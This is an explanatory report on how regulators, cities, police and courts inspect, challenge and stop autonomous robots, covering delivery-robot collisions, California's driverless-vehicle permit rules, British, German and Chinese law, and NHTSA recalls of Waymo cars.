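# Institutional accountability for autonomous robots: how outside authorities inspect, challenge and stop machines

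## What outside accountability for robots requires

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides and acts physically without a person choosing each action. Examples include driverless taxis and the robots that carry food along sidewalks or patrol for police. When one of these machines hurts somebody, the company behind it will usually investigate. Outside accountability exists when a regulator, court, city or police force that neither built the robot nor runs it can find out what happened, hear objections and stop the machine without the company's permission.

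Ohio State University alone now has 125 delivery robots on its campus, and Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) reports that they made nearly 235,000 deliveries in the 2025–26 academic year.

On 12 September 2025 Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California, and filming a delivery robot that kept swerving into his path. When he sped up to get around it, the robot stopped and he ran into it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that his scooter has malfunctioned since. The robot's maker, Serve Robotics, examined the incident and said that software meant to predict pedestrians' movements and yield to them had instead made the robot block his way. The company said the full stop was the robot's "fail-safe state". Chaney's video drew more than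 26 million views, a lot of abuse, some death threats, and accusations that he had staged the collision so he could sue.

If a robot strikes a wheelchair user in another city tomorrow and nobody films it, outside accountability depends on who can get the robot's record of those few seconds, who has to listen if she objects, and whether anyone can take the robot off the street while the cause is still unknown. In Chaney's case, Serve itself explained the cause and promised a fix. He asked the company to set up an accessibility council, which it was free to refuse.

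### Inspection, challenge and intervention

Outside accountability for robots requires inspection, challenge and intervention, and none of these does much good without the other two. Inspection means obtaining and checking evidence of what a robot did and why. A challenge is a formal objection to a robot's action or its permission to operate, and someone has a duty to answer or decide it. Intervention means stopping, redirecting or restricting a robot or a fleet, from an emergency stop to the loss of a permit.

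A robot collision on Arizona State University's Tempe campus in September 2023 was well recorded, but little else came of it at first. In the campus police report, Van Buhler (2023) describes security-camera footage of a robot from Starship Technologies, a delivery company, rolling past a parking attendant. It abruptly reverses, knocks her down, moves off a few feet and then reverses toward her again while she lies on the ground. Police had footage of the collision from two camera angles that same morning. Starship told the officer that its own footage would take about 24 hours after the robots returned to dock, and asked for the woman's details so that it could offer her its insurance information and "promo codes". The officer marked the report "No Crime" and filed it for information only. Nearly three years later the attendant sued, as Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026)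 reports, so a court must now decide her objection.

An authority that orders robots stopped without knowing what went wrong can't tell how broad the order should be. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a crosswalk against a red light. A city bus braked hard, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship, which ran the robot, blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. The company routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated, according to an incident register entry, The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Closing that one junction to robots may be enough if Starship's diagnosis is right, but if its robots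 misread signals after dark more generally, every lit crossing in the city is suspect. Without the robot's data, a city official issuing an order that night could not have known which was the case, and would have risked leaving a dangerous robot running or removing many harmless ones.

Objections also need evidence. The Chicago Tribune (2026) reported on a Chicago man who said he needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot. A Serve representative said that he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, though the company later processed a claim for him. Without a shared record, anyone judging the dispute has to choose whom to believe. Chicago has since added a robot category to 311, its line for non-emergency complaints, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. A 311 complaint is a challenge in the sense used here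 only if an official has to respond to it. Operators need the same right to challenge decisions, since a regulator can misread a log and a city can ban a fleet for something another company's robot did.

### Who is involved

The manufacturer builds the robot and usually writes its software, and the operator runs it in service. Often one company does both, but the arrangement can be hard for bystanders to identify. *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) describes the Tallinn robot as belonging to Bolt and developed by Starship. In Jersey City, New Jersey, a cyclist whose shoulder broke when a robot pulled into his path hired a lawyer to sue both Uber and the robot's maker, Avride.

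Remote staff monitor the robots and help when one gets stuck. Emails that 404 Media obtained from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte for *‘Student Should Have a Healthy-Looking BMI’* include a Starship employee's account of a team whose only job was to monitor street crossings across all campuses and manually drive robots across when they took too long. A robot that looks driverless may therefore have a person controlling it at a critical moment, and a bystander has no way of knowing.

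Regulators grant or restrict permission and enforce safety rules. Cities manage sidewalks and curbs. Police secure the scene and look for offences, while courts settle claims and can compel a company to hand over evidence. Bystanders have no formal power over the robot. News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026) reports that after the Jersey City collision, a witness stood in front of the robot and blocked it with her leg while she took photographs, but it then drove on.

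It matters a great deal whether the operator or an outsider investigates an incident. Before Starship launched in Charlotte, it sent the university an incident-management document, which 404 Media obtained. Campus police were to record any incident and contact the company, whose own safety team would "lead the investigation". Starship told the university that company policy barred sharing video with law enforcement except in limited situations involving the prevention or detection of a crime. It later refused the university's request for operating data, saying the data could expose its intellectual property. The university had little bargaining power because Starship's contract was with Compass, the university's caterer.

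Internal oversight can still be good. The operator's engineers know the machine best, and Serve openly blamed its own software in the West Hollywood case. But Serve decided whether to investigate, how much to publish and what to change. An outsider has power over an operator only if it can get the same facts when the company doesn't want to disclose them.

### Some vocabulary

The **operational design domain** is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is approved to drive itself. A robotaxi's domain might cover certain city streets but exclude freeways or heavy fog. In Charlotte, university staff noticed two delivery robots outside what they took to be the service boundary, and a Starship employee replied that the robots could not navigate on unmapped pathways. Both may have been right if the company's map extended beyond the university's boundary.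 A domain does little to limit robots if only their operator defines it and can check it.

A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company sets out its claims, the tests behind them and the reasoning that connects the two. *Make Room for Robots*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that aviation and the nuclear industry already use safety cases. Outside experts can audit the argument or put the system through stresses that the company did not think of. A company that only certifies that it follows "industry best practices" gives them nothing comparable to test.

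A **minimal risk condition** is the stable state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue, usually a stop in a safe place. The safe place is the most important part of this definition. Serve's robot came to a full stop, but directly in front of an accelerating scooter. Stopping is often the safest thing a robot can do, but sometimes it is the hazard, which complicates any rule that lets outsiders halt a machine remotely.

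A **blockchain** is a shared ledger that no single party can secretly rewrite. Many computers hold copies and follow a common procedure for adding entries, so if a company altered its own copy, that copy would no longer match the rest. This protects entries from later changes, but it doesn't ensure that they were true when they were added.

A **smart contract** is a program stored and run on a blockchain. Its programmers set conditions and consequences in advance. For example, the program could stop assigning deliveries to a robot whose permit has lapsed. The program runs as written, even in cases the programmers did not foresee.

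### Why robots strain ordinary accountability

Traffic law is written for vehicles with drivers. After a crash, an officer can ask the driver for a licence, take a statement and write a ticket. In Tallinn, the municipal bus company said that a participant in an accident who leaves the scene without meeting the legal obligations may commit an offence. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an official: "The robot fled, if you can put it that way." It is not obvious that a robot can flee. Starship also disputes the facts, saying its telemetry puts the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes afterwards. The company's defence therefore rests on its own data, and police need that data to test the defence.

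Arizona law requires a company that operates delivery robots in the state to have an agent who actively monitors the device and can take control of it. The Tempe attendant's lawsuit therefore names an unidentified remote operator alongside Starship, and alleges that this person either failed to step in or steered the robot backward into her. Nearly three years later, her lawyers were still pleading both versions.

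Learned software makes it harder to find out why a robot acted as it did. Early industrial robots followed paths that engineers had programmed. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer generation that relies on foundation models, large neural networks trained on extensive data, to make plans and in some designs to turn camera images directly into actions. No engineer wrote the rule behind a particular swerve, so an investigator cannot look it up. A small change in what the sensors pick up, such as a bright sign behind a traffic light, can produce a very different action. However, developers generally train and test this software before they release it, and it does not keep learning on the street. If the operator keeps the exact software version and the sensor data, an investigator can in principle run that version on the same data again.

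A company can update the software on every robot it owns overnight. This is an advantage over human drivers, who have to learn from their mistakes one at a time. But it also means that a robot that an inspector approved in March may behave differently in April, and that one bad update can reach every robot at once.

Even without a bad update, identical machines can fail together. During a San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025, robotaxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops, as the rules require, but also asked remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests overwhelmed the staff, and Waymo later disclosed nearly 1,600 stoppages. Cars blocked intersections and hindered emergency crews, and one 911 dispatcher waited on hold with the company for almost an hour. Issues in Science and Technology attributes the problem to fleets with the "same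 software, same failure points". An officer checking each car might have found few violations to ticket, because the failure was in the fleet and its staffing.

Finally, most of the people these robots hit are not customers. A student who orders dinner by robot accepts the app's terms and can delete the app, but the parking attendant in Tempe and the bus passengers in Tallinn had agreed to nothing. Pedestrians never agreed to the risk from ordinary cars either, and lawmakers eventually protected them with driving licences, number plates and compulsory insurance. Issues in Science and Technology similarly argues that cities need not start from scratch, since disability-access law and commercial-use permits already apply on sidewalks. But many of the older rules depend on identifying a driver, and someone has to decide what will take the driver's place.

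### Who should hold the power

There are four main approaches. The first is to license operators, so that a company may run robots only under a permit that a regulator can tighten or withdraw, as California does with driverless cars. The second would treat robots as products and rely on safety agencies that can order a recall (a requirement to fix a defect in every affected unit, often through a software update) or on a new agency for robots. The third would leave the decision to cities, because their residents share the sidewalks with the robots and their emergency crews have to get past them. The fourth and most radical would write the rules and penalties into smart contracts. A program acting on reports from the physical world could then take money that operators had posted as a bond, without going through a public authority.

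## Licensing the companies that run driverless vehicles

In most countries a company may sell or run a new machine until somebody shows that it is dangerous, and much of that work often falls to the injured person. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company. It must persuade a specialist authority, with evidence, that its driverless fleet is safe before it may run the fleet, and again whenever serious doubts come up.

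The best argument for requiring a permit is that the operator knows more than the regulator after a crash. The operator has the logs and the engineers, while the regulator may have only a police report and a bystander's video. A permit lets the regulator act on a danger it cannot yet explain. If it first had to prove in court that the software was defective, the fleet would keep running while lawyers argued over access to the logs.

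In October 2021, a test car from the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, recounts that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) swiftly took away the company's permit. Federal investigators later traced the crash to tiny rounding errors, which the software had mistaken for a sign that it had the car's position wrong. The software shut itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV was able to get the cars off the road without knowing the cause. It reinstated the permit by late 2022 on condition that a safety driver sat in the car.

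The same reasoning now appears in the California DMV's definition of an "imminent hazard". The DMV can act at once, without establishing who would be at fault, if a severe injury is substantially likely should the cars keep running until an investigation is complete.

A permit also gives the company a reason to answer questions. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets the department suspend a permit if the company ignores a request for information or answers it late. The university in Charlotte could not make this threat when Starship refused to give it operating data.

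### California's permit ladder

California adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, replacing a set from 2018. A company must first test with a safety driver in the seat, then with the seat empty, before it can apply for deployment, which means ordinary service outside a test programme. Before it starts testing on public roads, it must show that it can pay $5 million in damages and must try the vehicles under controlled conditions. It may not charge passengers during testing.

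California DMV's press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the mileage required at each step as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The regulation also sets a lower requirement for slow vehicles and a further requirement for changing a permit later.

| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver, before driverless testing | Driverless test miles, before driverless deployment | Test miles for each later change to the permit |
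| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-speed (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Light (up to 10,000 lb) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Heavy | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

In California, a robotaxi company needs at least 100,000 test miles before it can operate commercially without drivers, and a trucking company needs a million. Truck developers may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states if they submit the reports that California would have required.

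According to the California State Assembly briefing, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver in June 2026, but only six had permits to test without one. Only three had ever received a permit to deploy driverless vehicles, and one of those, Cruise, had lost it.

Completing 50,000 test miles is weak evidence that a car will rarely kill anyone. Americans drive very roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so a car ten times as deadly as the average human driver would still have a better than 99% chance of finishing those miles without a death. Test miles are better at exposing common faults, such as freezing at intersections or braking for no reason. Applicants for driverless deployment must report the past year's collisions, hard braking and "immobilizations", meaning stops in a live traffic lane that a human had to clear.

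Evidence about rare disasters has to come from the safety case, which California defines as an argument that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The argument must cover five subjects. Functional safety covers what happens when a part breaks, while safety of the intended function covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design was not good enough. The other subjects are cybersecurity, the day-to-day running of the fleet and "artificial intelligence safety", which the DMV describes as the risks peculiar to machine learning. The company must also address 14 core topics, unless it can justify leaving one out. They include the likely hazards of the service, the delay on the link between car and remote staff, and how the company investigates its own crashes.

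Officials receive only a "comprehensive description" of the argument. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence can be "highly technical and voluminous", and that no single safety standard for automated driving exists, so each company must state which standards and methods it used. The DMV may call in outside experts, but its reviewers mostly read a company's account of its own tests. The application rules do not require a road test by a DMV examiner, which new human drivers must pass. The main safeguard against a false account is the penalty for lying. The company signs under penalty of perjury, and the DMV can suspend a permit immediately if the company has misrepresented anything about the safety of the system.

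The DMV must approve a complete application if the company's testing satisfies the department that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington points out that the regulations never define that phrase. The DMV can therefore demand more as the technology improves, but applicants have to guess how safe a system must be, and so does anyone who wants to argue that the DMV's standard is too low.

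### What a permit covers after approval

A deployment permit lasts until the company surrenders it or the DMV suspends or revokes it. The company has to come back for approval before it makes any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new vehicle model
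- different days or hours of service

New software is not on the list. Taken literally, the text requires an operator whose cars start work at six in the morning to file an updated safety case and test for another 25,000 miles before they can start at five. The same operator can replace the software that decides when to brake without asking for approval, provided the update changes none of the seven listed items. Between applications, the DMV relies on monthly or quarterly data and on its power to demand information about incidents. This may be the only workable arrangement when companies update their software so often, but it means the DMV is licensing a company's engineering habits much more than any particular version of its driving software.

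The rules also cover remote staff. A remote driver steers or brakes the vehicle in real time, and needs a DMV permit, three years with a valid licence and a nearly clean record. A remote assistant only advises the vehicle or gives it a new goal, and needs a valid licence and training for each kind of request. Both must be able to immobilise the vehicle and must follow instructions from police and firefighters. According to the California State Assembly briefing, the DMV has confirmed that a foreign driving licence counts, so these staff may work from another country. The rules limit working hours for remote drivers of trucks but not of lighter vehicles, although a California taxi driver must take a long break after 12 hours at the wheel.

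The rules set no minimum number of assistants. A company must describe how it decides how many to have on duty, but this would not have ensured that enough were available to handle the surge of requests from Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. California does now require companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

### Restricting a fleet without shutting it down

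Before April 2026 the DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but could not impose a milder penalty. That weakness became obvious in August 2023, days after another state agency allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge for rides around the clock. Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV did not want to close the whole service, so it got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

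On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash and paused it before the dragging. Cruise never resumed its robotaxi service.

This gives some support to the case for licensing, since the DMV shut down a dangerous service without waiting for a court. But for two months it had depended on the company's goodwill, because it was reluctant to use its only formal power. The DMV can now impose restrictions that it once had to negotiate. It may cut the number of cars, shrink the area, exclude certain roads or weather, shorten the hours or require a human on board. (The press release also mentions speed, which the regulation does not name but probably covers, since its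 list is open-ended.) California used a restriction of this kind in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

A smaller penalty is easier to impose, so the threat of it is more believable, but it isn't always enough. Cruise had already agreed to run half as many cars when one of them dragged the pedestrian. Cutting a fleet exposes the public to a fault less often, but it doesn't fix the fault.

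The DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice before it restricts or suspends a permit. It can act immediately if there is an imminent hazard, or if the company has misled it about safety, has deployed undisclosed functions or has an open federal recall on its driving software. After an immediate order, the company has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. To get a restriction lifted, the company has to submit data showing how it fixed the problem.

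This is hard on an operator that has done nothing wrong. It could lose three weeks of business before anyone hears its side, and the hearing will be run by the DMV's director or a member of the department's staff. A lawyer might also make use of a drafting error: one of the clauses on immediate restriction of a deployment permit refers to hazards from vehicle testing instead of deployment. Another clause covers deployment properly, so the DMV still appears to have the power to restrict these permits immediately.

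### Why a paid robotaxi needs a second permit

The DMV decides whether a driverless vehicle may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses charter transport, decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. A company that wants to sell driverless rides needs approval from both.

The division reflects the different needs of pedestrians and passengers. A pedestrian needs the car not to hit her, but a passenger also needs to find the right car, get help if a stranger blocks its way, and leave safely if it breaks down at night. The commission therefore requires a passenger safety plan that covers these situations and shows that the same protections work for disabled riders.

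The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows how the two permits work together. In November 2025 the DMV approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California, along with a new vehicle called the Ojai, but Waymo could not yet sell rides in the new areas. It filed a revised passenger plan in January, and in May the commission's staff asked for more detail on how Waymo kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it would protect riders during a major disruption. The staff approved the plan on 14 August 2026, which allowed Waymo to start charging for rides that day.

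San Diego's public transport agency had protested because it feared that stalled robotaxis would block its buses and trolley tracks, as they had blocked streets in San Francisco. It also wanted local governments to have a say. The commission's staff ruled that road safety was a matter for the DMV and that local control belonged in a separate rulemaking. They did not decide whether the agency was right, because they held that their job was only to check the passenger plan against the commission's existing requirements.

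That division is clear in law, but an objector must work out which office handles which part of a single event. If a robotaxi stalls on a trolley crossing with a passenger inside, one agency's plan covers the passenger's safety and another agency's permit covers the trolley's. The commission got useful answers about disruptions by asking its own questions rather than by upholding the protest.

California's split also helps when one company builds the driving system and another runs the taxi service, because each has its own permit that it can lose. The DMV gives its permit to the *manufacturer* of the driving technology, while the commission gives its permit to the *carrier* that sells the ride. Waymo is both manufacturer and carrier.

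### Britain's version, most of it not yet in force

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out this separation in a single law. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or software developer, applies for government authorisation of a vehicle and is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle travels with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown. Neither company can easily shift its responsibility for a bad turn or a stranded passenger to the other.

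The Act also sets a more definite safety standard than California does. Its safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted people. Officials must still work out how a careful and competent driver would have fared in situations that such drivers rarely get into.

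The government has a range of increasingly severe sanctions. It can order a company to comply with its obligations or put right the harm it has caused, fine it, or vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Hiding or falsifying safety information can be a crime. The Act also provides for specialist incident inspectors.

Most of this is still to come. The UK government aims to put the full Act into effect in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. Britain currently has an early route for passenger services, which opened on 15 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, reports that permits last at most five years, that the government is not charging fees for now, and that safety drivers in the pilot period need a taxi or private hire licence.

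The May commencement left out the section on civil sanctions for breaches of the permit scheme, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The transport minister had promised the month before that safety would be "independently assessed, monitored and enforced" (Lightwood, 2026, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*). For now, the authorities can enforce the scheme only through the permit itself, without fines for small breaches. California closed a similar gap in April.

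Local authorities have more power over driverless services in Britain than in California, where a company only has to notify them. If a service in Britain resembles a taxi or private hire service, every taxi licensing authority in its area must consent, according to the UK government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers criteria for that consent, including congestion, accessibility and the taxi trade as well as crash risk.

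The driverless permit was available but unused when London got its first robotaxis. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) describes the launch in early September by Uber and Wayve, a British developer, with a driver ready to take over. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars operate under ordinary private hire licences, which legally require a human. It is therefore not yet known how strictly officials will assess applications for the driverless permit, or how willing they will be to withdraw one.

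### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany legislated earlier, in 2021, and requires every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have a "technical supervisor". The Road Traffic Act defines the supervisor as a natural person, not a company, who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and clear it to perform particular manoeuvres.

The supervisor can approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes but does not drive it. If a delivery van blocks a street and the only way past is over a solid line, the vehicle stops, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. Even if the supervisor approves, the vehicle must still check the manoeuvre and must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone. When the vehicle puts itself into a minimal risk condition, the supervisor has to contact the people inside and take whatever steps road safety requires.

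The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, an authority under state law approves the area where it will run, and the vehicle must then be registered like any other. The vehicle's keeper (roughly, the operator) must make sure that somebody is doing the supervisor's job and must insure that person against liability.

The advantage of Germany's supervisor requirement is that a police officer or a court can get the name of the person who was responsible for a vehicle at a given moment. The injured attendant's lawyers in Tempe have no such name. But the supervisor works for the operator or its contractor, so this is still internal oversight, though the law makes it visible to outsiders. An outside authority still needs its own power to stop the vehicle. The Act also sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, so a mass breakdown could overwhelm Germany's supervisors as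 it did Waymo's staff.

### China's layers of permission

China bases its permits on ministry notices and city regulations. Under a November 2023 notice from four national ministries, a carmaker and the company that will use its vehicles apply together, with the support of a city government. The industry ministry decides whether to admit the vehicle, and the city decides which roads it may use. The first approvals, in December 2025, went to two models that still need a human ready to take over. Each approval limited the model to specific roads and a maximum speed.

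The transport ministry's December 2023 guidelines for commercial services let a driverless taxi fleet replace on-board safety staff with remote staff if the city government agrees. The fleet must have at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. California and Germany set no such minimum. The ratio guarantees some help if many vehicles break down at once, but it also makes driverless taxis expensive and would be odd to keep as the cars improve.

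Cities then add their own rules. Beijing's regulation, in force since April 2025, takes companies from road tests through trial operations to pilot services, in stages similar to California's. The main difference is that a Chinese city helps choose which companies take part and often wants the industry to succeed there. This lets the city monitor the fleet closely and gives it strong influence over the operator, but may also make it reluctant to embarrass a company it has sponsored.

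### The industry's objections

Some developers have welcomed licensing rules. The April rules ended a ban on heavy driverless vehicles, and Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the truck developer Kodiak welcomed the clarity. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that Kodiak's competitor Aurora was "encouraged", while Waymo was still reviewing the text. A permit can also reassure the public. In a 2026 poll by the pressure group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns.

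Cost is a common complaint. The $3,275 application fee for deployment is small compared with the cost of testing and paperwork. During the consultation, some commenters argued that California's safety case requirement went further than UL 4600, the industry standard. The DMV rejected this argument, according to the law firm Covington. Covington contrasts the requirement with the federal regulator's voluntary self-assessments, in which companies have tended to describe their products in general terms. Companies also worried about outside experts reading their secrets, and the DMV replied that its contracts would bind those experts to confidentiality.

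The DMV gave way on other points. It dropped a plan to make truck companies list every route after they called it unworkable for a growing fleet. It also stopped requiring a report each time a system disengaged, agreeing that these reports had revealed little about safety. But it kept heavy trucks off most local streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, citing homes and school zones. These look like reasonable compromises, although the public lost its record of disengagements.

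The 50,000 miles required at each stage are a small burden for a large developer. Ten cars driving 100 miles a day would finish them in 50 days. A start-up with two prototypes would need more than eight months at the same daily rate, so the rule favours companies that already have fleets.

Delay is a better objection. The commission approved Waymo's latest expansion almost nine months after the DMV did. Waymo took about ten weeks of that time to file its plan, and the commission took the other six and a half months. Commission staff had handled Waymo's two previous expansions in about six and eight weeks. Delay also does harm that nobody films. The National Federation of the Blind of California and Mothers Against Drunk Driving both supported the expansion, because waiting leaves some blind people without rides and some passengers in cars with drunk friends. How much harm the delay does depends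 on whether the new service is safer, which the permit process is supposed to check.

Licensing rules also differ from state to state. The Texas DMV has its own chapter of rules on authorisation and sanctions, under a 2025 state law. Texas relies on a company's statements that its vehicles meet the legal requirements and does not require set numbers of test miles at each stage. A truck driving from Dallas to Los Angeles therefore passes from one system into another. California has eased the problem by accepting truck test miles from other states and using the federal format for crash reports. It has not offered to accept another state's permit. If it did, a developer could apply in whichever state had the least demanding requirements.

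The April rules may not survive in their present form. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, have threatened to sue, and state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules. The rules also have a narrower legal weakness, because some of them cover how the vehicle is built. For example, they require a two-way voice link for emergency crews and a cabin indicator that shows when the system is driving. Covington warns that vehicle design may fall under the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, whose standards can override a state's. If a court agreed, California's DMV could still decide where and when a driverless car may run, but would have less say over its equipment.

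## Product-safety regulators and proposals for a robot agency

In American law, the federal government has long regulated how a vehicle is built, while the states have decided who may drive it, where and under what traffic rules. A carmaker sells the same model in fifty states, so a single national brake standard makes sense, while speed limits and driving tests can follow local needs.

A driverless car fits this division badly because its driver is part of its design. When a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus in Austin, it breaks a Texas traffic law. Its software may also make it a defective vehicle, which is a federal matter. The U.S. Code defines motor vehicle safety as protection from unreasonable risk of accidents arising from a vehicle's "design, construction, or performance", and passing a stopped school bus is plainly a matter of performance.

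Some people conclude that existing product regulators are enough. They see a robot that hurts people as a faulty machine, which governments have dealt with for decades. A national regulator can demand the maker's records and have a fault corrected in every unit in the country, while California's permits protect only people in California. A company that meets one national standard also doesn't have to ask permission again in each new state.

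### How a recall proceeds

American carmakers certify that their own new models meet federal standards and don't need federal approval to sell them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects once the vehicles are on the road. An investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which the agency's staff collect reports and question the manufacturer. If they are still worried, they do a deeper engineering analysis, after which they can ask the company for a recall.

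If the company refuses, the agency can follow the procedure in the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*. It makes an initial decision that a defect exists, publishes a notice and gives the manufacturer the information behind the decision. The manufacturer can then argue that there is no defect, or that the defect doesn't affect safety, and any other interested person can present arguments. The agency can order a recall only after this step. If the dispute goes to court, the agency can make the company warn owners in the meantime, under the U.S. Code's *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce*.

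Few cases reach that stage. A manufacturer that decides in good faith that its vehicle has a safety defect must itself notify the government. Waymo filed its recent recalls this way.

### The school-bus recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off. It then drove around the front of the bus and down the other side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the investigators thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

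They were right. Austin's school district alone had counted 19 by late November, an average of 1.5 a week, according to a letter from the district.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which manufacturers report defects. Its software has features that keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. These caused no trouble with school buses until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. The software then sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

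A national product regulator should be well suited to a fault like this, since one software release had put it in every car and another could remove it. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before there was a recall. Its safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and Waymo filed the report on 10 December. Waymo owns all the cars, so it had no customers to notify and no dealers to supply with parts.

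The filing put the cause on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific repair to check. On 9 November 2026 the agency opened a "recall query" into whether the update had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car.

Austin's letter had raised the same doubt a year earlier. Five of the 19 incidents in the letter happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. These incidents were weak evidence that the repair had failed, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November and some cars may still have had the old software. The violations that continued after November are much stronger evidence.

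One possible explanation is that Waymo and the school district were counting different things. Waymo's report covers one error, in which the driving system incorrectly identified the car as obstructing the bus, and links 12 citations to it. The district counted every car that passed a bus illegally, whatever the reason. Waymo could have fixed that error while its cars continued to pass school buses illegally for other reasons.

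NHTSA has strong powers of inspection. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to provide video of at least 30 seconds before and after each possible violation, the software's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go, and an explanation of the software's decisions. If Waymo failed to answer fully and on time, it could face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series. But NHTSA sent the letter on 3 December, after every car had the update, and gave Waymo until 20 January to reply. Waymo could also ask the agency to keep business information confidential, so a parent in Austin might never see the most useful parts of the answer.

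Anyone may also petition NHTSA to investigate a defect. The agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days, and must publish its reasons if it denies the petition. A petition suits a school district with a list of incidents better than a person with one minor injury, because NHTSA decides whether a product is defective, not who should pay for an injury.

The agency is weakest at intervention. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils travelled to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to the company, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to, but did not order it to. To force a company to stop, NHTSA would generally have to complete the recall procedure or get the government's lawyers to persuade a court to order it.

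### Two recalls in November 2026

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update to fix this problem on 6 November, again before filing the recall.

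The other recall had no repair, and for now Waymo's remedy is to keep all 4,488 cars off freeways. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company's cars had been in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and in three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had already filed a recall over freeway construction zones, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

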